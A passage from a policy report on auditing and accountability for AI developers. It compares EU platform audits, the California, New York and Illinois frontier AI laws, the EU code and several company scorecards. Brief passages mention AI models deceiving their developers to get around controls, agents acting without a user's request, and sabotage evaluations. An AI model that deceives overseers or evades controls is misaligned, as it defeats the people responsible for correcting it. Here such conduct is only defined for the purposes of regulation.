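Frontier AI avoids part of this problem because it has few developers and they are well known, so people would notice if one of them published no audit. But a company can still be left to decide whether a requirement applies to it. Anthropic, for example, judges for itself whether a model has reached the level that triggers an outside review. A lawmaker could deal with this by requiring any company that thinks a rule doesn't cover its model to sign a statement giving its reasons. Anyone could then see if a company broke the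 rule by staying silent, and a regulator could punish false statements.

Local Law 144 also puts the duty to audit on the wrong company. Most employers rent their hiring software, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's model or its training data. Larkfield, the invented email company, would be in the same position if a law made it audit the language model inside its agent. Its auditor could test the model's answers but would need the developer to explain how the model produced them.

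### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires the companies that run them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

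A company that receives less than a fully positive opinion has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead. It must later publish the audit and this response. It may remove confidential passages, but the regulators get the full versions. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The company therefore has to answer the auditor in public, which none of the AI reviews so far has required, and a regulator can enforce the rules.

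The weakness is that platforms choose and pay their own auditors. The Act tries to limit this conflict of interest by forbidding fees that depend on the result, barring auditors who have recently sold the company other services related to the audit, and making companies change auditors after ten years. Gujarat's ordinary audit system also had safeguards, including a three-year limit, yet 29 per cent of its readings were falsely reported as compliant. The comparison is limited because European platforms use auditors with more to lose than a small Gujarati firm, but it is still a reason to test the audits instead of trusting the safeguards.

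Platform auditors find some duties harder to check than others, as AI auditors will too. They can fairly easily check whether a platform keeps a working public archive of its advertisements. But two competent auditors could disagree about whether it has done enough to address risks to elections or to children's health, because they may have different opinions of what counts as enough. A regulator could most easily recheck factual findings like the first, by sending a second auditor to repeat a random sample of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. For AI companies, that would mean starting with plain facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it described on the model it released.

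## What do the new laws require?

Illinois will be the first American state to require AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, under SB 315, which Gov. JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information and report incidents, but not to undergo annual outside audits. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and the voluntary code of practice for complying with it includes outside testing.

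New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). All three state laws cover models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, which is ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceeded the states' computing threshold in 2026, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027.

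Larkfield, the fictional email company, would have no obligations under the state laws because it builds on another company's model. The laws also cover only catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without supervision. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a leak of customers' private messages would almost never qualify.

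| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit from January 2028 | Rules from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Safety documents | Public framework and model reports | Public framework and model reports | Public framework and model reports | Model report to the EU's AI Office |
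| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Staff who report dangers | Protected | No protection in the Act | Protected | Protection counts as a sign of a healthy risk culture |
| Outside assessment | Company describes its use of outsiders | Company describes its use of outsiders | Yearly independent audit | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
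| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

### Frameworks and model reports

The state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Companies used to write these frameworks voluntarily. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

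California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these topics, and Illinois's law uses the same word. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which might give a regulator slightly better grounds for rejecting a vague document.

In New York and Illinois, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies could still weaken or drop their promises to pause, as four have already done, but they would have to explain why publicly.

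Developers must also publish a report with each new model, and a system card can count as this report if it has the required contents. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. In New York and Illinois, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, but they still matter because the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents both began inside OpenAI.

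The EU's arrangement relies more on the regulator than on the public. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies that sign the code must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market.

### Incident reports

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown (2025). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York and Illinois keep the 24-hour rule but shorten the ordinary deadline to 72 hours from when the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

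These deadlines probably wouldn't have applied to the Medicare breach, though they look strict compared with the 29 days or more that OpenAI took to warn Services Australia. In New York and Illinois, an event is a critical safety incident if someone is killed or injured after a model's weights are stolen or its developer loses control of it, if a catastrophic risk causes harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the agent was deceiving the company.

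New York nearly had a broader definition. The version that Gov. Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Medicare breach would have had a better chance of qualifying under that wording, but amendments replaced it three months later.

The public will learn little from these reports, because both states exempt them from freedom of information requests. New York will publish anonymous totals every year from 2028, and Illinois from 2029. In Bovens's terms, a state agency becomes a forum that can question the company, but outsiders won't be able to tell how well it does so.

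### Staff reports

Illinois forbids developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors each quarter, except with a director whom the report accuses.

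This might not have helped Korbak in his dispute with OpenAI over talking to METR, because that list of recipients doesn't include private evaluators. Illinois also added a sentence to its general whistleblower law that protects employees who disclose breaches of the Act in good faith, without specifying whom they must tell. An employee who told METR about an actual breach might have some protection, but one who shared a broader worry about safety probably wouldn't. The AI law also doesn't list retaliation among the violations that carry million-dollar fines.

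New York's Act has no staff protections, although some summaries list them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is less strict than Illinois's law. The Code treats a whistleblower policy that staff know about, and the absence of retaliation, as signs of a healthy risk culture.

### New York does not require an audit

New York does not require a yearly audit under the signed texts, though legal summaries disagree on this point. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a yearly independent audit with a published report. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* also mentions audit duties and gives a start date of 1 July 2027, whereas the state's official listing of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027.

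The confusion probably comes from earlier drafts. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Sen. Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, required a yearly independent audit, protected staff and let the attorney general see the full audit report. The New York State Senate's amended bill, which Hochul signed in December, contained neither the audit nor the staff protections. Developers only had to review their own safety protocol each year. In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the text again, and the resulting law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no audit requirement either.

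MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reaches the same conclusion and notes that California's final law doesn't require audits either, even though the state's AI policy working group had recommended them. Both states require developers to disclose how they use outside assessors. A New York developer with minimal outside testing could apparently comply by describing it honestly.

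### What the Illinois audit involves

The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely resembles the one that New York dropped, including the lead auditor's signature. It applies to large developers from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

The duty to publish a framework also starts on 1 January 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives the same date for model reports, incident reports and staff protections. The statute sets no separate date for these, however, so they begin a year earlier with the rest of the Act. The company must engage an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first published audit report could appear well after January 2028.

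#### Who can be an auditor

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. These exist for company accounts, but there are hardly any for frontier AI, so the first auditors will largely have to decide what good practice is. The Act doesn't create a licensing system for auditors or a body to inspect them.

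Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, so an auditor couldn't own shares in its client. The company can still choose the auditor, pay it directly and replace it after a critical report, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This is much like the ordinary system in Gujarat. Illinois adopted none of the reforms tested there, and it doesn't make companies change auditors after a set number of years.

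#### What the auditor can see

The company must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. This puts the auditor in a stronger position than METR had in the Anthropic reviews, where access depended on an agreement. However, the Act doesn't expressly require the company to let the auditor run its own tests on a model, so some audits may rely mostly on documents and interviews.

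To protect secrets, the company may insist that the auditor work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Some security is reasonable, but an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to defend a conclusion the company disputes, and another auditor will struggle to check the work.

#### What the report contains and who sees it

The auditor must state whether the company substantially complied with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, model reports and statements about risk. If there were material deviations, the report must explain them and recommend improvements to the company's compliance procedures. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor must describe its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and list the people involved.

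The state's incident-reporting and staff-protection rules are in other sections of the law, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. The auditor may still examine some of the same matters, because a framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with a high-level summary. The company can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety. It must describe in general terms what kind of information it removed and why, but the auditor doesn't have to confirm that the cuts were fair, which METR did for Anthropic.

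State officials also get a redacted version. National Law Review reports that officials receive the full report, but the statute gives them access only "with redactions". This is a serious weakness, because an attorney general who suspects that a company has hidden an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret can't check simply by requesting the report. New York's first draft would have let the attorney general read the unredacted report.

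Unlike large online platforms in the EU, an Illinois developer doesn't have to reply to its auditor's recommendations. It could publish the same criticism from its auditor two years in a row without explaining why it had changed nothing.

#### Penalties

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It can be fined for having no audit, failing to publish a required document, not reporting an incident, misleading people about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework. Only the Illinois attorney general can seek these fines, and must go to court to do so. Private citizens can't sue under the Act.

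By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, a company that skipped its first audit might risk a fine no larger than the price of a thorough audit. Bad publicity and the higher limit on fines for repeat violations should still deter most companies, but a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to need the audit.

New York considered much larger fines. The first draft would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation by a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing to train its models. The version Hochul signed in December set the limit at $10 million, and the 2026 amendments cut it to $1 million.

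### A weak framework can pass the audit

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed the Act and the framework that the company wrote for itself. The Act sets no maximum level of risk for a model.

Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test whether each model could help someone with biological weapons before its staff use the model widely. It misses the deadline for one model, and the auditor reports a material deviation. A rival promises only to "consider appropriate evaluations" and to act on them "as warranted". The rival tests less, but the auditor finds no deviation. The first company gets the worse audit and could be fined, although it is probably safer.

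Companies that expect an audit have a reason to promise less. The requirement to cover all ten topics limits this a little, and critics can compare the published frameworks. An auditor might also write that a promise was too vague to check, which would be one of the most useful findings an Illinois report could contain.

The December 2025 version of New York's law prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the developer's own protocol. Amendments later removed that rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Hochul's complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her complaint had some merit, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model's risk is unreasonable, and a company might not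 learn where the limit was until a court ruled on it.

This difficulty is the best argument for auditing companies against their own frameworks. Legislators can't easily write tests for models that don't exist yet, and any fixed list would soon be out of date. Developers know their systems better than any regulator and can revise a framework within weeks. The law then penalises them for breaking the promises they have published. New York's legislators give a similar reason in the findings that open their Act, where they say that the major developers already write frameworks voluntarily but don't all provide consistent and sufficient information.

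The law may already have affected one company's documents. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the three states' rules, according to Mondaq. The states made companies describe their approach to the same topics, which helps readers compare them, but matching headings don't show how demanding the promises are.

### The objection about subjective judgement

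TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that auditors would be making subjective judgements. The Act does require auditors to judge whether compliance was "substantial", whether a deviation was "material" and whether senior staff have enough authority. Two competent firms could disagree on all of these, and because there are so few settled standards, neither could easily prove the other wrong.

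Financial auditors make judgements too, and companies and investors still rely on them. In Illinois the auditor has to disclose its methods and evidence, so readers who dislike an opinion can see how it was reached. A critical report doesn't automatically lead to a fine, because the attorney general would have to bring a case in court.

Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers amended the bill to clarify the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets. They did so in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency, Anthropic and a group called Secure AI. OpenAI endorsed the bill as one of the country's strongest frontier AI safety laws.

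Supporters also argue that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own conduct. California's working group called independent risk assessment essential to "align commercial incentives with public welfare". According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker warned that without such rules a few companies could "evade accountability" and leave ordinary people to bear the consequences.

TechNet's objection is strongest against an audit of whether a model is safe enough, which Illinois didn't adopt. That would require far more judgement than checking whether a company ran a test it had promised. Legislators could make the Illinois audit even more objective by limiting it to such facts, but it would then reveal even less about whether the promises were any good.

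### Outside evaluators under the European code

The EU's code approaches outside assessment from the other direction. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, while the code's evaluators test the model itself. Its safety chapter requires companies to have independent external evaluators do this. Kris Yotam's wiki's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out two exceptions:

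- The company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, based partly on comparable benchmark results.
- The company can't find a suitably qualified evaluator.

The similarity exception makes sense for a minor update, since repeating every test would waste the time of the few organisations that can do the work. But small changes add up, and a company that compared each new model only with the one before could end up with a model very different from any that outsiders had tested. It would be safer to compare each model with the last one that outsiders evaluated.

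Evaluators are in short supply, and a company shouldn't have to withhold a product because nobody is free to test it. But the company does the searching, and it may prefer not to find anyone. The AI Office could make this exception harder to misuse by asking which evaluators the company approached, when, and on what terms.

The code is also voluntary. The AI Act is binding, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show they comply with it in other ways. A company that doesn't sign could still use outside evaluators, but the code wouldn't require it to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter may nonetheless shape what people around the world expect of developers.

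### Enforcement and federal opposition

California's law has been in force since January 2026, but the New York and Illinois laws cannot be enforced until they take effect on 1 January 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers over general-purpose models that allow it to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. These powers go well beyond fines because the Commission can examine the model itself instead of relying on the company's report.

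In December 2025, a week before Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would need Congress or the courts to override one. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act.

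The order didn't stop Illinois, and *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported in June that some states were increasingly passing their own laws. According to Mondaq, the administration has since created a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers.

Illinois's emergency agency can let developers follow designated federal rules instead of the state Act, but only if those rules also require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. New York has a similar arrangement, but only for incident reports. Congress could still pass a law that expressly overrides both states' rules. The Illinois Act similarly prevents the state's cities from regulating frontier models by reserving that power for the state.

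## How much do scorecards learn from the existence of a programme or audit?

Few customers or voters will read the frameworks, model reports and audits that the new state laws require. Many will see only a grade or ranking based on them. Three recent scorecards collect evidence on bounties and outside testing in quite different ways.

| | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AI Agent Index |
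|---|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2026 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Covers | 9 companies | 13 companies, with one leading model each | 30 agents |
| Evidence | Public documents and a survey | A report by the company, or by the researchers if it won't write one | Public information and correspondence with developers |
| Scoring | Experts' letter grades, without fixed weights | 100 indicators worth a point each | 45 fields per agent |
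| Indicators on bounties, reporting and outside tests | 3 of 37 | 5 of 100 | Fields for bounties and third-party testing |

### Grades, points and blank fields

For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gathered public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent a survey to the nine companies, five of which returned it. Its staff then filled in grading sheets. The sheet on bounties describes each programme's scope, rewards, secrecy rules and promised response times, so an expert who reads it learns much more than whether a bounty exists.

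Seven outside experts graded the companies. Bounties, outside testing before release and independent review are three of the six indicators in the Risk Assessment area, and the other three concern companies' own tests. Each expert gave each company one letter grade for the whole area and decided how much each indicator counted. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

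If every indicator in the area counted equally, the bounty indicator would make up one thirty-sixth of the overall grade. Moving it from an F to an A would add 0.11 to a company's score, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Doing the same for all three outside indicators would add 0.33, about the difference between a C and a C+. The real effect may be larger or smaller, but outsiders can't calculate it because the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential.

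Fixed weights would make the grades easier to check, but they would remove the experts' main advantage. An expert can mark down a bounty that excludes the most dangerous flaws, whereas a formula would give it the same credit as a better one. The institute acknowledges that this freedom makes grades less consistent between experts. It also can't verify the companies' claims, so it has to assume their official reports are truthful.

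*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 questions, with one point for each adequate answer. (A foundation model is a large model that can serve as the basis for many products.) Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports on the other six from public sources. Two team members separately scored each of the 1,300 answers, agreed on 89.4 per cent, and settled the other 138 by discussion.

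Each company then saw its scores and could reply, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Allowing replies is fair to the companies, since researchers can overlook a document, but it also favours companies with staff to spare for replying.

A company earns the point for bounties only if its programme is public, the programme covers the model, and the company discloses the main terms. OpenAI earned the point, but Anthropic did not because it had left out key terms. xAI was running a bounty for conventional security flaws, but it scored nothing on the seven indicators for monitoring after release, which include the one for bounties.

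Only five of the 13 companies disclosed which outside organisations they had contracted to evaluate risks: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues measure what companies publish, so a company that missed this point may still have had its model tested. Google, for example, has used testers without naming them. IBM earned all seven points for monitoring after release, which is a good sign of openness, but a company could earn all seven and still handle individual reports badly.

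*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 AI agent products. Its six categories include evaluation, safety, and autonomy and control. Researchers found no public information for 198 of its 1,350 fields, according to the University of Cambridge. These gaps are mostly in the categories for safety and for how agents interact with other systems. Developers gave no data from third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents.

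Web-browsing agents have the most gaps, with 64 per cent of their safety fields blank, compared with 63 per cent for business agents and 43 per cent for chat agents. Thirteen agents work with very little human supervision, and developers have published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them. A blank field may mean that nobody did the test or that the developer kept the result private. Researchers had the same difficulty with New York's hiring law.

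Scoring each product also exposes a gap that a company-wide score can hide, because a company's bounty and outside tests may cover its main model but not the agents it built on that model. The researchers included only developers worth more than $1 billion, so Larkfield, the invented email company, would probably have been too small.

### Why the average transparency score fell

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025 (rounded down to 40 in the paper's summary). Greater secrecy among AI companies explains part of the fall, but the researchers had also changed the questions and the companies they scored.

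Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by altering, splitting or merging old ones. They also raised the standard. A company could once earn a point by roughly describing what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the last stage of development.

The researchers added the questions about bounties, disclosure policies and safe harbour in 2025, so the index can't show whether such programmes had become more or less common since 2024.

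*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the official summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists four companies scored for the first time. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Some high scorers from 2024 had also left the list. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to 49. Comparing only these nine removes roughly two-thirds of the 17-point drop, even before allowing for the harder questions.

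The nine companies' scores also moved in different directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Mistral had written its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably explains part of its fall. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 in 2025, against 25 for those whose reports the researchers wrote. Companies that refuse to write a report may be more secretive, but the researchers also can't publish facts that only the company knows.

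Harder questions don't explain all of the decline, because some companies also stopped publishing facts they had published the year before. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing provider, but neither did so in 2025.

### Contradictions in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its grading sheets and the survey answers along with the grades, so outsiders can check its work. Some entries on outside scrutiny don't match the rest of the report.

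The institute's staff entered "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies on the sheet for independent review of safety evaluations, although METR had already published its three reviews of Anthropic's reports. The institute doesn't explain the omission, but its definitions suggest a reason.

The indicator covers experts whom a developer commissions to check its tests for dangerous abilities, including by judging the quality of the tests and the company's interpretation of the results. METR did a good deal of both when it reviewed Anthropic's arguments about sabotage and automated research, though a strict reader could decide that this review was a different kind of work.

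The choice of model probably mattered too. The sheet covers one leading model per company. For Anthropic that was Claude Opus 4.7, but METR had reviewed reports on earlier models. The columns link to each model's system card or similar document, and if the staff relied mainly on those documents, they could easily have missed a review on METR's own website.

Elsewhere in the same report, the institute credits Anthropic's safety framework for its policy on external reviews of risk reports, but it gives no credit for the reviews themselves. One expert wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit", which is defensible because METR had not checked the company against stated criteria. But anyone who took "Not Mentioned" to mean that no outsider had examined Anthropic's evidence would be wrong.

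The summary lists catastrophic risks among those Meta's bounties cover, but the grading sheet limits the bounties to privacy and security. This discrepancy is harder to explain. The staff wrote the sheet from Meta's own rules, whereas the summary seems to draw on the experts' comments. An expert may have conflated Meta's new safety framework, which does cover catastrophic risks, with a bounty programme that Meta hadn't updated to match. This is a guess, because the institute gives no source for the claim. A yes-or-no checklist would have hidden the discrepancy, because it would have recorded a yes for Meta whichever risks the bounties covered.

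In the survey, Google ticked an option stating that the documentation for Gemini 3.1 Pro described every late change to the model, but its own comment contradicted this and pointed to the fuller report it had published for an earlier model. The staff copied the ticked option into the grading sheet and left out the comment. In the appendix, Google's answer about Gemini also appears in OpenAI's column, although the grading sheet records that OpenAI released the same version it had tested.

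The survey also asked about out-of-date models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google had to label several answers as being about Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the table but a C+ in the text. Its score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+.

Wan and colleagues made similar errors. They give Meta 31 points in one place and 28 in another, and Anthropic 46 and 43. Only the higher figures produce the published average. Both scorecards are still useful, and a wrong entry on one indicator could hardly change a company's overall grade by much. But such an error matters to someone who uses a single entry to decide whether outsiders have checked a company.

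### What a "yes" is worth

Even a perfectly accurate "yes" may reveal little about a company. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to measure how little. Let *p* be the chance that a company is accountable before anyone looks at the evidence, *a* the share of accountable companies that have the programme, and *b* the share of unaccountable companies that have it. Once someone learns that a company has the programme, the chance that it is accountable becomes:

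*p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Piao and colleagues found that 8 per cent of model providers had no channel for reporting flaws. Nobody knows how many providers are accountable, so this example uses invented numbers that fit that 8 per cent. Of 200 providers, 100 are accountable in Bovens's sense, and 95 of those have a channel, as do 89 of the other 100.

| What an outsider learns | Accountable | Not accountable | Chance that the company is accountable |
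|---|---|---|---|
| It has a channel | 95 | 89 | 52% |
| It has no channel | 5 | 11 | 31% |
| An outsider published a critical finding and the company fixed the problem | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| It has no such finding and fix on record | 60 | 92 | 39% |

Finding a channel raises the belief from 50 per cent to about 52, which is too small a change to justify much searching, while finding none lowers it to about 31 per cent. Finding no channel is therefore more informative, but only 16 of the 200 companies lack one.

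Different invented rates would barely improve the first result. If 184 companies have a channel and only 100 companies are accountable, at most 54 per cent of those with a channel can be accountable. Channels are too common to set a company apart. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 64 per cent of all 264 companies had a channel, so if half were accountable, the ceiling would be 78 per cent. A rarer programme could be better evidence, but it might be rare only because small companies can't afford it.

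The third row of the table covers companies that fixed a problem after an outsider published a serious criticism. Suppose 40 accountable companies and eight unaccountable ones have done this. The belief that a company with this record is accountable then rises to about 83 per cent. Such a record is harder to acquire than a disclosure channel, because the outsider had to get enough access to find the problem, the finding had to leave the company, and the company had to act on it. The eight unaccountable companies might have fixed the problem only because a newspaper embarrassed them.

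The result depends on the ratio of 40 to 8, which is a guess. If 20 unaccountable companies had such a record, rather than 8, the belief would rise only to 67 per cent. The result also depends on the starting belief. A sceptic who thinks a company has a 10 per cent chance of being accountable would move to just under 11 per cent after finding a channel, or to 36 per cent after finding a published criticism and a fix.

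A company without such a record may still be accountable, as 60 of the invented ones are. Outsiders may not have looked, or may have found nothing serious. The evidence is also about accountability rather than safety, so a report of a dangerous flaw can reasonably make someone more confident that a company answers to outsiders and less confident in its product.

Researchers could replace the invented rates with real ones by checking whether companies with a programme later behave better than those without one, as King and Lenox did for chemical plants. But AI companies have no comparable public record of harm yet.

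### Why companies adopt programmes without changing their conduct

The invented example assumes that 89 out of 100 unaccountable companies open a reporting channel. Four theories from outside AI help explain why so many might do so.

The economist Michael Spence asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how education could raise a worker's pay even if it taught nothing useful. In his example, an employer values one group of workers at 1 and a more productive group at 2, but can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group half as much. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, while a more productive worker would spend only 0.75. Education separates the groups because it costs the less productive workers more.

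A security.txt file is as easy for a careless company to publish as for a careful one, so having one doesn't show which kind a company is. An audit that the company can't edit or stop could show this, because a careful company risks little beyond the fee, while a careless one might lose customers. An agreement to keep bad findings secret removes that risk, and with it most of what scorecards could learn from the audit's existence. High spending alone isn't enough either, since a large reward for a jailbreak may show only that a company is rich.

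The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a different explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt the departments, policies and procedures that others expect of them because doing so earns trust and support. When those structures interfere with daily work, organisations keep them separate from it and avoid close inspection. This can happen without dishonesty, since the people who run a safety programme may believe in it completely while the teams that launch products never have to consult it.

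Whistleblowing comes closest to this pattern. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. The best policies forbid retaliation and list several ways to make a report, but they score at or near zero on how the company should investigate reports and check that the system works.

Meyer and Rowan's theory also predicts that companies facing the same expectations will come to look alike. Wan and colleagues gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators. All five Frontier Model Forum members they scored ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members publish, and suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies with similar businesses might also give similar answers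 without copying anyone.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread through British public life and argued that it often became a ritual. Auditors tended to check an organisation's own system of controls, because a system leaves records they can examine, while the quality of the work itself is much harder to judge. The audit reassured people whether or not the work was good, and organisations changed their habits to become easier to audit.

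Power's criticism can apply to a management certificate for AI, or to an audit that only checks whether a company has followed its own framework. It doesn't fit every outside check, though. METR's questions led Anthropic to discover that it had given a wrong answer about its own training, and a ritual check is unlikely to have done that. A clean audit report looks the same whether the company is sound or the auditor was careless. The best way to find out which is true is to have a second team repeat some of the work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

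The last theory is that scorecards can make the signs they measure less informative. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later simplified this idea, now called Goodhart's law, to say that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In the invented example, a popular scorecard might persuade six more unaccountable companies to open a channel. Each group would then have 95 companies with a channel and five without, so knowing whether a company has a channel would not change the 50 per cent probability that it is accountable.

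Some companies shape their answers to suit the scorers. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers, and nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of the samples. IBM also published facts that no other company disclosed, so its high score does not come only from good presentation. But a less open company could copy the format.

Scorers can change the questions to stay ahead of companies, as Wan and colleagues did, but this makes it hard to compare one year with the next. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, which makes trends easier to follow but gives companies more time to work out what earns credit. Its experts are free to decide how to weigh the evidence, which offers some protection because a company can't be sure how much a new policy will help its grade.

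### The case for counting a first programme

Supporters of presence indicators can accept all four theories and still argue that a first programme is worth having. A company can't act on reports it has no way to receive. Even a programme opened mainly for show needs someone to read the reports, rules for which ones qualify, and a manager who can get flaws fixed. The staff involved may later ask for a bigger budget or a wider scope.

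A programme also gives outsiders something specific to argue about. When Larkfield closes Ines's report as out of scope, she can point to the published rules and ask the company to change them. Without them, she would have to persuade the company to care about outside reports at all. Critics can likewise compare Meta's whistleblowing policy with the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

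The early history of the Foundation Model Transparency Index supports this argument. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 on the same 100 indicators. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal processes for preparing their reports. AI21 Labs went from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025, even though the indicators had become harder to meet. In Gujarat, too, the researchers improved a weak audit system that already existed, and setting one up from nothing would have taken much longer.

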